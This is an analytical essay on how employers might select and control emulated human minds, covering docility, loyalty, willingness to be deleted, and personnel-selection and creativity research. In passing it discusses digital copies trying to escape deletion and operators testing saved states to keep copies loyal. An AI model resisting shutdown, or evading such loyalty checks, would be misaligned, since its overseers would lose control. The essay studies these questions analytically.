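Chapter 11 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* starts from an economy that he credits to Hanson, with little regulation, secure property and cheap digital minds. Bostrom adds that some clans might spend their property, some might copy themselves until their members were so poor that they died almost as fast as they multiplied, and some might copy more slowly than their capital grew, so that each member became richer. If two clans own equal amounts of hardware, and one runs its members at subsistence while the other gives each member ten times as much, the first clan has ten times as many members. A typical emulation would therefore come from a clan that was willing to multiply into poverty, even if no employer had looked for that trait.

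Employers might also select for willingness. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide from January 2015, Bostrom argues that digital workers might live much like slaves without legally being slaves, and that selection might favour those who like living that way. He expects employers to switch many copies off after a job, like Hanson's spurs, which favours minds that accept being switched off. He also raises the possibility of workers who would choose to give their wages to their owner. Hanson's review of slavery treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as three distinct property rights. A worker who gladly obeys and gives away her pay voluntarily gives up control of her actions and income, so an owner could get much of what slavery offers from someone legally free to leave.

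One commenter in the reading group called selection for such donors "fanciful", because wages near subsistence leave little to donate. The commenter was probably Hanson, since another participant addressed the writer of a closely related comment as Robin. He thought employers would care instead about whether people would agree to make new copies of themselves that earned low wages. If many people would, employers could select for this willingness without giving up much else.

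The point about wages is correct if pay only just covers the cost of hardware, but Hanson estimates that pay could be up to about four times that cost. If a copy costs 100 a month to run and earns 200, an employer gains as much from a worker who returns the surplus as from one who keeps it but produces 100 more. A legal minimum wage for emulations would create the same kind of surplus, and employers could get around the law by choosing workers who are willing to return it.

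As with docility, the loss in ability depends on how rare willingness is. If it is unrelated to ability and half of Hanson's ten billion people have it, the best willing person produces only 2 or 3% less than the best person overall. If one person in a million has it, the loss is about 45%.

Another participant expected volunteers to be easy to find, even with almost no promises about how employers would treat their copies. He thought the obvious candidates were egoists who did not identify with a copy and so did not care what happened to it. But such people would probably make bad templates, because the copy would inherit the egoism and have to live under the agreement itself. An employer needs someone whose copy will still accept the terms, and can find that out only by running a copy.

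### Whether willing workers would be happy

In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a section of the same chapter, Bostrom warns against imagining how an ordinary person would feel in an emulation's place. Operators could adjust an emulation's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. In the economy he describes, the owners of capital would choose whichever mood brought the highest return, so the workers' happiness would depend on which mood made them most productive at a given job.

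Most people today call themselves "quite happy" or "very happy", with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, and Bostrom considers this a possible reason for optimism. If people have been at least moderately happy in most times, places and occupations, moderate happiness may help a human-like mind to function. But he thinks this inference is weak, because a disposition that helped hunter-gatherers on the savanna might not help a modified emulation in a virtual office. Cheerfulness may have spread because it signaled good health and good standing to other people. In that case, humans may be more cheerful than their work requires, and an employer who already has a full test record for a template would have little use for the signal.

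Happy workers may also be more prone to flights of fancy, which employers would not want in most jobs. Bostrom suggests that a sullen or anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes might be more productive. To show how bad this could be, he imagines a worker on a steep treadmill who will get no break until she dies in 49 years.

On the other hand, emulations need not suffer injury or illness, and pleasant virtual surroundings would cost little. If joyful eagerness were the best state for most work, their lives could be very good. Bostrom claims only that nobody knows which mood would prevail, and he would like someone to keep the power to intervene if it were a miserable one. (Research on enjoyment of work, discussed later, bears on this question.) If he is right that mood would be easy to adjust, choosing a naturally cheerful template should matter little, since an operator could add the cheerfulness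 afterwards.

### Shulman's loyal lineages

A participant in the reading group objected that humans have evolved strong motives against working only for someone else's benefit, and that an emulation would keep those motives. Another answered that the employer might be the worker's own clan, and that the sacrifice would then be like helping close relatives. Shulman had built his 2010 paper around this possibility. He calls a group of related emulations a *superorganism* if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

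Members of such a group have an economic advantage because they let the operator delete them. An operator who starts every short task from the worker's best saved state must delete enormous numbers of copies, and copies who cared mainly about themselves would try to escape. An operator who trains many copies by different methods and keeps only the best must delete the rest too. Shulman points out that some of the methods discovered this way will suit only the mind the operator tested them on. A lineage that allows more experiments on itself therefore builds up a lead that others cannot simply copy.

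The advantage could outweigh very large differences in talent. Even if working from the best saved state only doubled output on short tasks, an employer with Hanson's pool of ten billion people could choose from only the one in several million who accepted deletion and still do as well as with the most talented person who refused it. The gain would presumably be smaller in jobs that depend on knowledge built up over months, although Shulman suggests saving a new state once the worker has learned what the task requires.

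Shulman traces the willingness to be deleted to beliefs about personal identity or to values. People who hold that psychological continuity is what matters in survival might regard being deleted and replaced by a copy saved the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening out. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. The philosophers had nothing at stake in their answers, and Shulman notes that the question concerned a person's future self, not a sibling copied from the same ancestor.

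Other people might think that deletion is death but accept it as long as other copies carried on their commitments, as a soldier might die for her country. Shulman concludes that the best candidates for emulation would be productive and have suitable values and views about identity.

An employer would have reason to care which of these motives a template had. Somebody who believes she lives on in her other copies may accept deletion calmly without being loyal to anyone. The soldier's acceptance depends on the cause, and she may resist an employer who betrays it. Loyalty to a clan also differs from obedience to an outside owner. A devoted clan could be harder to bargain with than the same number of strangers, because no member would undercut the rest. Caplan's selfish owners would have reason to avoid Shulman's most loyal workers unless those workers were loyal to the owners themselves.

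Shulman proposes keeping emulated workers loyal by testing saved states. Every copy made from a saved state begins with the same motives, so an operator could learn a lot about the copies' loyalties by putting some of them through psychological tests and staged situations and inspecting the software that runs them. Later experience might change a copy's values, so copies would agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced with fresh copies of the tested state. The operator could spread the cost of the tests over every copy, like the cost of training. If an emulation became bitter after ten years, the operator could still make loyal workers from a state saved in the first year.

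The template need not be fully devoted at the outset, because even a self-interested one would have reason to strengthen loyalty among her descendants. Shulman imagines an emulation, A, who is about to become two copies, B and C, and who cares only about her own future selves. If she cares equally about both, she will usually do best by making B and C care equally about each other.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the same gains. Before copying, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to live. He accepts that this would select somewhat for people who took such terms peacefully, but says devotion to a clan would require much more selection.

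He also thinks that strong shared values would have drawbacks. Copies adapt to their jobs, and operators may have no easy way to merge what the copies have learned into one mind. A clan that relied on brief copies of one central emulation could therefore lose much of its innovation, and its single mind might be worse at every task than a specialist. Evolution and culture have also long shaped human minds to work in loyal teams, so pushing them further in that direction would probably reduce some other ability, such as mental agility.

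The objection about innovation applies mainly to a clan that uses one state for everything. Shulman's operator could keep a separate state for each trade and replace it when a better one appeared, though each replacement would need testing. Contracts are weakest near the end of a copy's life, when it has little to lose by breaking one. An employer who controls the hardware can stop the copy, but until then still depends on it to do the work honestly. Under both forecasts, employers would favour templates who accept an early end. Greater devotion would be worth seeking mainly where disloyalty could cause very large losses. Shulman's example is piracy, because a single stolen file could let a rival make as many copies of an improved worker as it liked.

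### Alexander and the power to edit minds

In a blog post, *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), Alexander argues that brutal competition, together with the power to edit one's own mind and other people's, would eliminate everything that was not directly productive, such as love, family, art and hobbies. The title refers to Bostrom's image of an extremely advanced society that contains no conscious beings to enjoy it. Bostrom had argued more generally in "The Future of Human Evolution" that minds that spend some of their resources on things they value for their own sake lose ground to minds that spend everything on growth. He thought that only global coordination could stop this.

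In his post, Alexander imagines that agents who occasionally gave up income for a principle would die out over the first million years. In his Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em* two years later, he applied the argument to Hanson's much shorter period. Employers would first copy people who like hard work and don't miss leisure, then begin to alter them.

Hanson suggests that many productive emulations might accept a tweak to suppress sexual desire. Alexander says that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already do that, and he expects the tweak to come almost immediately. He also imagines a simulated stimulant that acts only on selected brain regions. An emulation has no body for the drug to harm, and an operator could reload a damaged mind from a backup, so employers would have little reason not to give it to workers constantly. Those workers might become unable to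 let their minds wander.

Alexander worries most about a change that would give employers control of workers' reward centres. Combined with the stimulant, it could produce people who never think, or want to think, about anything but the assigned task. He considers this a more abject condition than slavery. In terms of Hanson's three property rights, the employer would control the worker's pleasure and pain, and through them her actions, regardless of the law on her wages.

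Selection alone could hardly produce such a worker, because employers can only choose among people who already exist. Every added requirement shrinks the pool. If one person in ten meets each requirement and the requirements are independent, ten requirements reduce ten billion people to a single candidate, who would on average have ordinary ability. By Hanson's estimate, the best person in the full pool would produce about 4.5 times as much. Requirements that tend to go together would shrink the pool less. For example, people who live for their work may well have fewer hobbies. Even so, an employer who ruled out every unprofitable interest could not expect to find a brilliant worker.

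Editing, unlike selection, does not shrink the pool of candidates. An engineer could take the best worker available, remove one interest after another, and might arrive at a combination of traits that no human has ever had. The engineer is limited to changes that don't damage the rest of the mind. Employers could also select people who consent to being edited, and leave the remaining changes to engineers. A participant in the reading group predicted that in a low-wage economy some people would consent to extensive modification with very few assurances if the alternative was starvation.

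Hanson's general answer is that brains are too complex to strip down in this way. In his reply to Shulman, he doubted that a large mind's values would separate easily from its other parts. If he is right, a tweak that removed a worker's love for her family might also weaken the sympathy she uses with clients. Suppose thoughts of her children take up 2% of her working time, but removing her attachment to them would reduce her output by 3%. The edited template would then lose to the original in a competitive market. Alexander says that love is not *directly* productive, but an indirect contribution would be enough to preserve it.

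The mind's complexity offers less protection against trial and error. An operator who experiments on thousands of copies, as Shulman imagines, needs only an occasional success and doesn't have to understand why it worked. Many small changes, each harmless in tests, could eventually produce a mind quite unlike any human one. Hanson's answer is therefore more convincing as an argument against the quick removal of whole human capacities than against their gradual loss over a long period of competition.

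### Disagreements that evidence can address

Part of the dispute is about whether emulated workers would be slaves. Caplan predicted that they would be, and Hanson argued in an exchange on Econlib (2016) that most people in history were not slaves, even when competition was strong. Studies of present-day workers cannot settle this question because the answer depends on future laws. Evidence about people, animals and existing AI systems can help more with the following questions.

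| Question | Where the forecasters differ |
|---|---|
| Which traits make a worker productive? | Hanson expects ability, grit and political skill. Caplan puts more weight on docility, and Shulman on loyalty and views about identity. |
| Does compliance harm complex work? | Hanson thinks that extreme submission would. Caplan expects the savings on control to matter more. |
| Do the most productive workers enjoy their work? | Hanson expects them to love it. Bostrom thinks that an anxious or joyless state might be more productive. |
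| Can anyone change one trait and leave the rest of a mind intact? | Alexander expects engineers to remove whatever does not pay. Hanson expects the parts to be hard to separate. |
| Do copies keep their motives in new situations? | Shulman relies on tested states and early deletion. Hanson expects values to diverge as copies adapt to different work. |
| What does an economy lose by relying on very few minds? | Shulman stresses the gains from shared loyalty. Hanson expects few clans too, but warns that copies of a single mind would innovate less. |

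## Which traits predict job performance

The *validity* of a score used to select workers is its correlation with their later job performance. A score with a validity of 1 would rank applicants perfectly, and one with a validity of 0 would be useless. Whatever the market rewards, employers can't pick the best templates unless they can predict who will perform well. Validity studies also show which traits accompany good performance, and therefore what else employers would copy by choosing good performers.

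*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on 19 selection methods, from intelligence tests to handwriting analysis. It used meta-analyses, which pool many studies so that chance errors in small samples largely cancel. Job performance was usually measured by supervisors' ratings. The figures for cognitive ability, which intelligence tests measure, came from US Department of Labor data on more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. The validity of cognitive ability, meaning its correlation with job performance, was 0.58 in professional and managerial jobs, 0.51 in jobs of medium complexity and 0.23 in completely unskilled jobs.

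Many of the figures in that summary now look too high. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the old estimates with its own revisions and adds personality traits that the earlier list left out.

| Score | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
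| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample (doing part of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Extraversion | – | 0.11 |
| Agreeableness | – | 0.10 |
| Emotional stability | – | 0.09 |
| Openness to experience | – | 0.06 |

These are averages over very different workplaces. In about one setting in ten, conscientiousness has a validity below 0.02. Agreeableness has a validity below −0.08 in about the same share of settings, meaning that more agreeable workers do slightly worse there.

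### Why the estimates fell

Suppose a firm tests its applicants, hires the top half and rates them a year later. The rejected half are never rated, so a researcher can compare scores with performance only among those hired, whose scores vary less. The correlation then comes out too low, an effect called *range restriction*. In this example, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 0.6 times that among all applicants. The standard correction would raise an observed correlation of 0.20 to about 0.32.

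In about 80% of validity studies, researchers instead test people who already have the job and whom the firm chose in some other way. If the firm hired the top half of applicants based on an interview that correlated at 0.5 with the test, the standard deviation of test scores would shrink only to about 0.92 of its value among applicants, and the correction would raise a correlation of 0.20 to no more than 0.22. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argue that earlier meta-analysts took large correction factors from the other kind of study and applied them to this kind. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they saw no sound basis for estimating the range restriction.

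Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, defend the old figure for cognitive ability. They point out that firms often re-examine tests they already use for hiring, and that dismissals, promotions and resignations also narrow the range of people in a job. They add that nobody needed to guess the range restriction in the Department of Labor data, because the test's manual gave the spread of scores in every sample. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, reply to similar critics that settings with substantial restriction are uncommon. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) again defend using such tests in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

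More recent data give even lower estimates. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found an observed validity of 0.16, or 0.22 after correction. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, also found a steep fall over time, which they attribute to education. As more employers demand degrees, applicants for any one job have become more alike in ability, so a test has smaller differences to detect.

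If they are right, the low recent figures suit ordinary hiring better than the choice of a template. A law firm wants to know how well a test separates people who already have law degrees, but an operator looking for a young mind to scan and train could consider anybody, including people who never had the chance to go to university. Correcting the figures to the range of the whole working population may overstate how well the test works for the law firm, but it is close to what this operator needs. Hanson expects the first scans to be of professionals at the peak of their careers, and the lower figures apply to them. Ability would probably matter more once operators began scanning young people.

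### What a test score can find

Suppose a test has a validity of 0.3, close to the revised figure for cognitive ability. The highest scorer among 1,000 people is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean on the test, so her expected job performance is 0.3 × 3.2, or about 1 standard deviation above the mean. The best performer in the group, who is probably someone else, is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean in performance.

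Schmidt and Hunter convert this into output by multiplying it by how much workers' output varies. One standard deviation of performance is worth 19% of average output in unskilled and semi-skilled jobs, 32% in skilled jobs and 48% in managerial and professional jobs. The top scorer among a thousand workers would therefore produce about 18%, 31% or 47% more than the average worker, depending on the type of job. The best-performing manager among a thousand would produce about 155% more than the average manager.

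At a validity of 0.3, even the top scorer has about a one in seven chance of performing below average. A firm that hires a hundred high scorers can tolerate a few who perform poorly, but a firm that copies one high scorer a hundred times risks having every copy perform poorly.

Employers can predict performance better by combining scores. Sackett and colleagues calculate a validity of 0.61 for a weighted combination of cognitive ability, conscientiousness, integrity, a structured interview, life history and judgment in described work situations. At that validity, the top scorer among a thousand people would be expected to perform about 2 standard deviations above the mean, with less than a 1% chance of being below average. Leaving out cognitive ability lowers the validity only to 0.56.

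### Trying out the copies

A more direct method is the job tryout, in which a firm hires with little screening, watches the new workers for six to eight months and dismisses those who fall short. Schmidt and Hunter list its validity as only 0.44. Tryouts are also expensive because poor workers can do serious damage in the meantime. Many supervisors let their standards slip because they dislike dismissing people.

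Copying removes much of the expense. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation would finish an eight-month tryout in about six hours. The operator could also repeat the trial with many copies of the same mind and average the results. If the errors in a tryout with a validity of 0.44 were purely random, averaging ten copies would raise the validity to 0.84, and averaging a hundred would raise it to 0.98. Averaging would not remove errors common to every trial, such as a supervisor's weakness for flattery.

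But a trial requires a scan, and the first scans would destroy the brain, so tests would still be needed to choose whom to scan. Trials could then be used to choose whom to copy. The figures below assume a test with a validity of 0.3, trials that measure performance perfectly, and Hanson's estimate of how output rises with ability.

| How the operator chooses | Performance, in standard deviations above the mean | Output relative to the median person |
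|---|---|---|
| Highest test score among 1,000 people | 1.0 | 1.3 times |
| Highest test score among 1 million | 1.5 | 1.4 times |
| Highest test score among 1 billion | 1.8 | 1.5 times |
| Trials of 1,000 people picked at random | 3.2 | 2.1 times |
| Test 1 million, scan the top 1,000, then run trials | 4.1 | 2.6 times |
| Trials of all 1 million | 4.9 | 3.1 times |

Trying out about twenty random people would, on average, find somebody as good as the top test scorer among a billion. The test is useful as a first filter, since it raises the expected best performer from a thousand trials from 3.2 to 4.1 standard deviations above the mean.

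Trials could also detect differences too small for a human employer to notice. Hanson's gap between the two best people in ten billion is roughly 3%. If a worker's output varies by 20% from day to day, an operator would need about 350 one-day trials of each template to distinguish a 3% difference from chance. With enough hardware, all the trials could run in parallel in a couple of minutes.

Even this would miss some qualities. A lawsuit or a product launch takes months however fast the lawyer or manager thinks, so an operator would have to test lawyers and managers in simulated cases. Rare failures are harder to find than small differences in output. A worker who would steal from the firm on one day in ten thousand has about a 97% chance of completing 350 one-day trials without stealing.

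Employers can run a trial without a theory of which traits matter, which is the most important feature of trials for the dispute between Hanson and Caplan. If docile workers need less supervision, an employer can account for that by subtracting the cost of managers' hours from the value of the output. The employer could then compare a wilful template with a docile one on the same measure that decides which of them survives in the market, and would get whatever traits the winner happened to have.

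### Whether a few stars produce most of the output

The number of winners would depend on how much the best workers outperform the rest. For managers and professionals, Schmidt and Hunter's figures roughly agree with Hanson's estimate that the best person in ten billion produces four to five times as much as the median. If each standard deviation adds 48% of average output, the best person, 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, would produce about four times the average. In unskilled work, the best person would produce only 2.2 times the average. Both calculations extrapolate a pattern among ordinary employees far beyond anyone in the data.

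In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) think it is a mistake to start by assuming that job performance follows a bell curve. They assembled 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and compared how well each sample fitted a bell curve and a power law, under which extreme values are much more common. Their first study counted articles by 490,185 researchers in the leading journals of 54 academic fields, and the power law fitted better in every field. They left out workers whom only a supervisor had rated, because firms often make these ratings fit a bell curve, either by instructing supervisors or by adjusting the ratings afterwards. In *Star Performers in Twenty-First Century Organizations*, Aguinis and O'Boyle (2014) argue that changes in the nature of work have made star performers more important.

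If job performance follows a power law, there would be far fewer viable templates than Hanson's estimate implies. For example, if the share of people who exceed a given output is inversely proportional to the square of that output, there would be a 50% chance that the best person produces at least 41% more than the second-best. On average, only three other people in the whole population would produce more than half as much as the best, compared with two or three million on Hanson's assumptions.

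Critics replied that the choice of measure and sample can create this shape. The study of researchers is open to that objection because it included only people with at least one article in a leading journal, and they averaged fewer than two. Counts so close to the minimum of one could hardly form a bell curve, even if the researchers' abilities did. A poor fit to a bell curve is also weak evidence for a power law, because Hanson's log-normal distribution has a long upper tail too.

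Several of the other measures, such as the award nominations and votes that O'Boyle and Aguinis used, record success in contests with a limited number of winners. A thousand copies of a popular politician would split her votes. A successful novelist already reaches millions of readers with one book, and her copies would mostly compete with her for those readers' time. Copying is more useful in work such as surgery, where each patient needs some of the surgeon's time. That also limits how many operations one surgeon can do, so the best surgeon is unlikely to do forty times as many as a typical one. The most extreme distributions therefore probably come from occupations where copying the best worker would add least. Hanson's figures seem a more reasonable guide for jobs that would need many workers, though they could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

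### The traits that come with performance

If trials did find the best performers among ten billion people, about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean in performance, the revised validities suggest they would average roughly 1.3 standard deviations above the mean in conscientiousness, 0.7 in extraversion, 0.6 in agreeableness and emotional stability, and 0.4 in openness. The estimate for cognitive ability depends on how much to correct for range restriction, which is disputed. A validity of 0.22 puts their average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, in the top 8% of the population. A validity of 0.31 puts it in the top 2 or 3%, and one of 0.51 in the top one in about 1,800.

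Each trait on Hanson's list therefore predicts job performance in the direction he expects, but only ability and conscientiousness would clearly distinguish his workers from other people. Many successful clans would be introverted or disagreeable.

Copying would also change how much these traits are worth. Cognitive ability predicts how much people learn in training even better than it predicts performance, with a validity of 0.56 in Schmidt and Hunter's summary. But learning speed would matter less to a clan, which spreads the cost of training over all its copies, so a slow learner who ends up equally skilled would be nearly as good a template as a fast one. Ability might matter more once the work begins. Sackett and colleagues expect it to matter more for the best work people can do under observation than for their usual work over months, which also depends on effort. As an example of observed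 work, they cite US Army studies from the 1980s in which trained observers watched soldiers do tasks such as repairing a radio. An emulation that starts each short task fresh and well rested would be much more like those soldiers than like an ordinary employee. Conscientiousness might then matter less than it does now, because the worker would have less boredom and fatigue to overcome.

The validity tables do not include docility, but Hanson's reading of personality research linked it to neuroticism, agreeableness and low openness. If docility consisted of those three traits in equal parts, and they were uncorrelated, the revised figures imply a validity of about −0.03. On this rough estimate, docile people perform about as well as others. This weakens any claim that employers already prize docility, but it also helps Caplan's argument, because the employers he describes could choose from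 the most docile tenth of the population and lose little beyond having fewer people to choose from.

Integrity tests offer Hanson better support. Employers use them to avoid hiring people who steal, fight, drink at work or sabotage equipment. Their revised validity equals that of cognitive ability, and in Sackett and colleagues' combination of six scores, integrity gets a larger weight than ability. Schmidt and Hunter report no correlation between the two, so an employer could select for both without sacrificing either. But somebody who doesn't steal may still argue with instructions. The tests also partly measure emotional stability, whereas docile people tend to be more neurotic. The results are evidence that employers gain from trustworthy workers, which Hanson also predicts, but only weak evidence that they gain from submissive ones.

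A supervisor may give a high mark to someone who produces a lot or to someone who is easy to manage. Sackett and colleagues complain that researchers often do not record what went into a rating. Some used a single overall mark without indicating whether the supervisor should consider only the tasks or also helpfulness and good behaviour. The low validity of agreeableness, 0.10, suggests that ratings do not reward pleasantness very strongly, but the validity rises to 0.19 when the questionnaire asks how people behave at work instead of in general. The 0.19 could partly reflect better work and partly easier management. Easier management saves money for an owner who pays for supervision, but a supervisor's rating may give it more or less weight than the savings justify.

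On present evidence, Hanson's forecast does better than Caplan's. Ability and conscientiousness predict performance in most jobs, and these studies give no evidence that the most submissive people perform best. But they do not test Caplan's main claim that docile workers are cheaper to control. A better test would use a firm where output can be counted in both routine and complex jobs. Researchers would measure new workers' readiness to accept direction before they started, preferably by watching how they responded to unwelcome instructions, and then record output and managers' time separately. The sample would need many unusually docile people, in case docility helps in moderation but does harm at the extreme. If docile workers saved more in managers' time than they lost in output, even in complex jobs, Caplan's forecast would become much more plausible. We would still learn little about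 owned workers, because everyone in the study could quit.

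## Whether compliant workers are less creative

Supervisors' ratings suggest that docile people do ordinary jobs about as well as others, but few ordinary jobs require much creativity. Hanson and Caplan disagree most about the jobs that do, where workers have to find a better method or notice that the current one is failing. Hanson thinks very submissive people would do such work badly. Caplan expects the savings from controlling them more cheaply to make up for any lost creativity.

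"Docile" can mean agreeable, rule-following, obedient or loyal. An agreeable person is warm and avoids conflict. A rule-follower keeps to the procedure even when nobody is watching. An obedient person does what someone in authority says, even if she thinks it is a mistake, and a loyal person wants what her employer or clan wants. Suppose a manager tells an engineer to build a bridge to a faulty design. An agreeable engineer may keep quiet to avoid a quarrel. A rule-follower would check the design against the building code and report the fault. An obedient engineer would build the bridge, and a loyal one would object because a collapse would ruin the firm. Caplan's workers are mainly obedient and Shulman's are loyal, so evidence against one kind of compliance need not count against the other.

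### Personality and original work

*A Meta-Analysis of Personality in Scientific and Artistic Creativity* (Feist, 1998) was the first quantitative review of personality and creative achievement. Feist found that creative people were more open to new experience, self-confident, ambitious, dominant, hostile and impulsive than other people, and less conventional and conscientious. Caplan's owners would avoid most people who fit this description.

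The differences are smaller than the adjectives suggest. *Exceptional ability may correlate with personality traits*, a set of notes by Matuschak, reports that creative scientists score 0.50 standard deviations higher on independence than less creative ones, 0.39 higher on extraversion and 0.31 higher on openness. These figures seem to come from Feist. With a gap of 0.50, about three in ten of the less creative scientists would still be more independent than the average creative one. Feist's general description also covers artists, and an employer looking for a chemist has little reason to choose someone with an artist's temperament.

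A 2016 meta-analysis by Maciej Karwowski and Izabela Lebuda found that people's belief in their own creativity correlated at 0.47 with openness, 0.26 with extraversion, 0.13 with conscientiousness and −0.12 with neuroticism. The correlation with agreeableness, 0.07, was too small to distinguish from zero. Conscientious people thought themselves slightly more creative, whereas Feist found creative people less conscientious, so the evidence on rule-following is mixed. Both reviews found a positive link with openness.

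That matters because low openness is one of the three traits Hanson associates with docility. The rough calculation described earlier gave docility a correlation of −0.03 with ordinary job performance. The same calculation with the 2016 figures gives a correlation of about −0.30 with creative self-belief. The correlation with actual creative work is probably weaker, partly because openness questionnaires also ask people how imaginative they are.

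Agreeableness seems to have less effect on whether people have original ideas than on whether those ideas get used. Hunter and Cushenbery (2014), in *Is Being a Jerk Necessary for Originality?*, ran two laboratory studies, with 201 and 291 participants. In the first, as The Independent describes it, students spent ten minutes alone typing ideas for a marketing campaign, then twenty minutes in groups of three agreeing on a joint plan. Groups tended to use more of their disagreeable members' ideas. In the second, participants worked online with partners who were secretly working for the researchers. When these partners were supportive and creative, disagreeable participants made less creative proposals. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Disagreeable Personality Can Help Get Original Ideas Noticed*, Hunter and Cushenbery concluded that disagreeableness is generally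 unrelated to having original ideas but may help to get them heard. The Psychologist cautions that students who meet briefly in a laboratory may not behave like colleagues who work together for years.

Some of the hostility in Feist's results could arise because studies that identify creative people by their reputations tend to pick those who fought for their ideas. An employer who could read every copy's notes would have less need for workers who do this.

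But the worker has to write the idea down. Organisational psychologists use the term *voice* for suggestions and objections that employees raise unasked. In 2001, Jeffrey LePine and Linn Van Dyne reported that agreeable people cooperated more but spoke up less. The owner of docile copies could order them to report every fault and possible improvement. They would then report the faults they had noticed, but probably not those that only a sceptical person would look for.

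Even a weak link between docility and inventiveness could decide whom employers copy. Feist's gap in independence corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24 with creativity. If docility had the same correlation in the opposite direction, very few highly inventive people would be docile. Choosing from the most docile tenth of ten billion people would then reduce output by about 20%, compared with 7 or 8% without the correlation. Under the invented control costs used earlier for Caplan's argument, an owner would give up at most about 12% of output for docility, and a correlation of only about −0.1 would produce that loss. Hunter and Cushenbery's first study couldn't rule out a correlation that weak, because with 201 people the margin of error is about 0.14 in either direction.

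### Fear of failure

Owners would also choose how to motivate the people they copied, and Caplan expects them to use quotas backed by threats. In laboratory experiments with 379 participants, Ederer and Manso (*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, 2013) tested how different contracts affect people's willingness to explore. In the main task, each participant ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods and chose its location, price, colour and recipe from more than six million combinations. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a strategy for the business district that worked fairly well. The school was a better location, but only for players who also changed the recipe and the price. Players could either refine the inherited strategy or accept lower profits while they looked for a better one.

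| Contract | Pay | Players who found the best location |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | The same every period | 60% |
| Performance pay | Half the profits from all 20 periods | 40% |
| Exploration | Half the profits from the last 10 periods | 80% |
| Exploration with a threat of dismissal | As above, but the game ends after 10 periods if profits are too low | 45% |
| Exploration with a threat and compensation | As above, with a payment to anyone dismissed | 65% |

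Players on the exploration contract lost nothing by failing early and profited later from what they had learned. Players on a fixed wage also lost nothing by failing, but they searched less carefully. Only 55% of them kept a proper record of their choices and profits, compared with 82% on the exploration contract. The threat of dismissal removed most of the benefit of the exploration contract.

Caplan's quotas closely resemble that threat. Ederer and Manso point out that the threat discouraged exploration because players could reach the required profit without exploring. Likewise, a frightened copy whose quota matched the results of earlier copies would do best to repeat what those copies did. The owner could set the quota above what known methods yield, but would not know whether any copy could meet it, and would have to carry out the threat more often.

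Ederer and Manso assigned the contracts at random, so the differences between groups came from the contracts rather than temperament, and the experiment does not show that docile people explore less. Caplan could use the result, because someone docile enough to work without threats might explore diligently if the owner told her to. Much would depend on why she was docile. Among players on performance pay, the more risk-averse were less likely to find the best strategy, so quotas would probably hamper an anxious worker more than a placid one. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials, lists a replication in China and the United States with more than 500 planned participants and an end date of April 2026.

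Each copy in a clan might also leave the exploring to the others. In another experiment, Ederer found that people on standard performance pay tried to free-ride in this way. Participants innovated most when their contracts rewarded long-term success with a mix of individual and group incentives. Members of Shulman's clans would care about joint success without such incentives, so loyalty might encourage them to explore even when self-interest would discourage it.

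Research funding offers evidence from real careers. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared 73 life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who depended more on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Hughes typically funds a person for five years, reviews the first term leniently and pays for two more years if it ends the appointment. The NIH funds particular projects, usually for three to five years, and is less forgiving of failure. After weighting the prize winners to resemble the Hughes scientists before appointment, the researchers estimate that Hughes funding led scientists to publish 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% for citations.

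Hughes scientists also published 35% more "flops", papers with a lower citation rank than anything they had written before their appointment. Flops rose no faster than their papers overall, so the share that failed hardly changed, which weakens Azoulay and colleagues' view that the extra flops are a sign of bolder research. The increase in highly cited papers is better evidence, although Hughes chose its scientists for their promise and gave them generous budgets. Nintil, a blog on science and economics, suggests that the effect may be too large to be true and questions whether the method would work beyond a narrow elite. The second doubt matters less for templates, since an operator would copy only an elite anyway.

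Azoulay and colleagues also describe how NIH reviewers advised Mario Capecchi in 1980 to drop a project on targeting genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. An obedient scientist would have dropped the project, but perhaps a merely prudent one would have too. The story also leaves out everyone who ignored similar advice and failed.

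### Threats, effort and care

Evidence about owned workers has to come from history. In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, Fenoaltea (1984) modeled when owners of unfree workers use pain and when they use rewards. Some work, such as hauling ore, depends mainly on effort, which an overseer can see and fear can increase. Other work, such as tending vines, depends mainly on care. Fear and anger improve physical performance more than mental performance, and a resentful worker can do damage that nobody notices until later.

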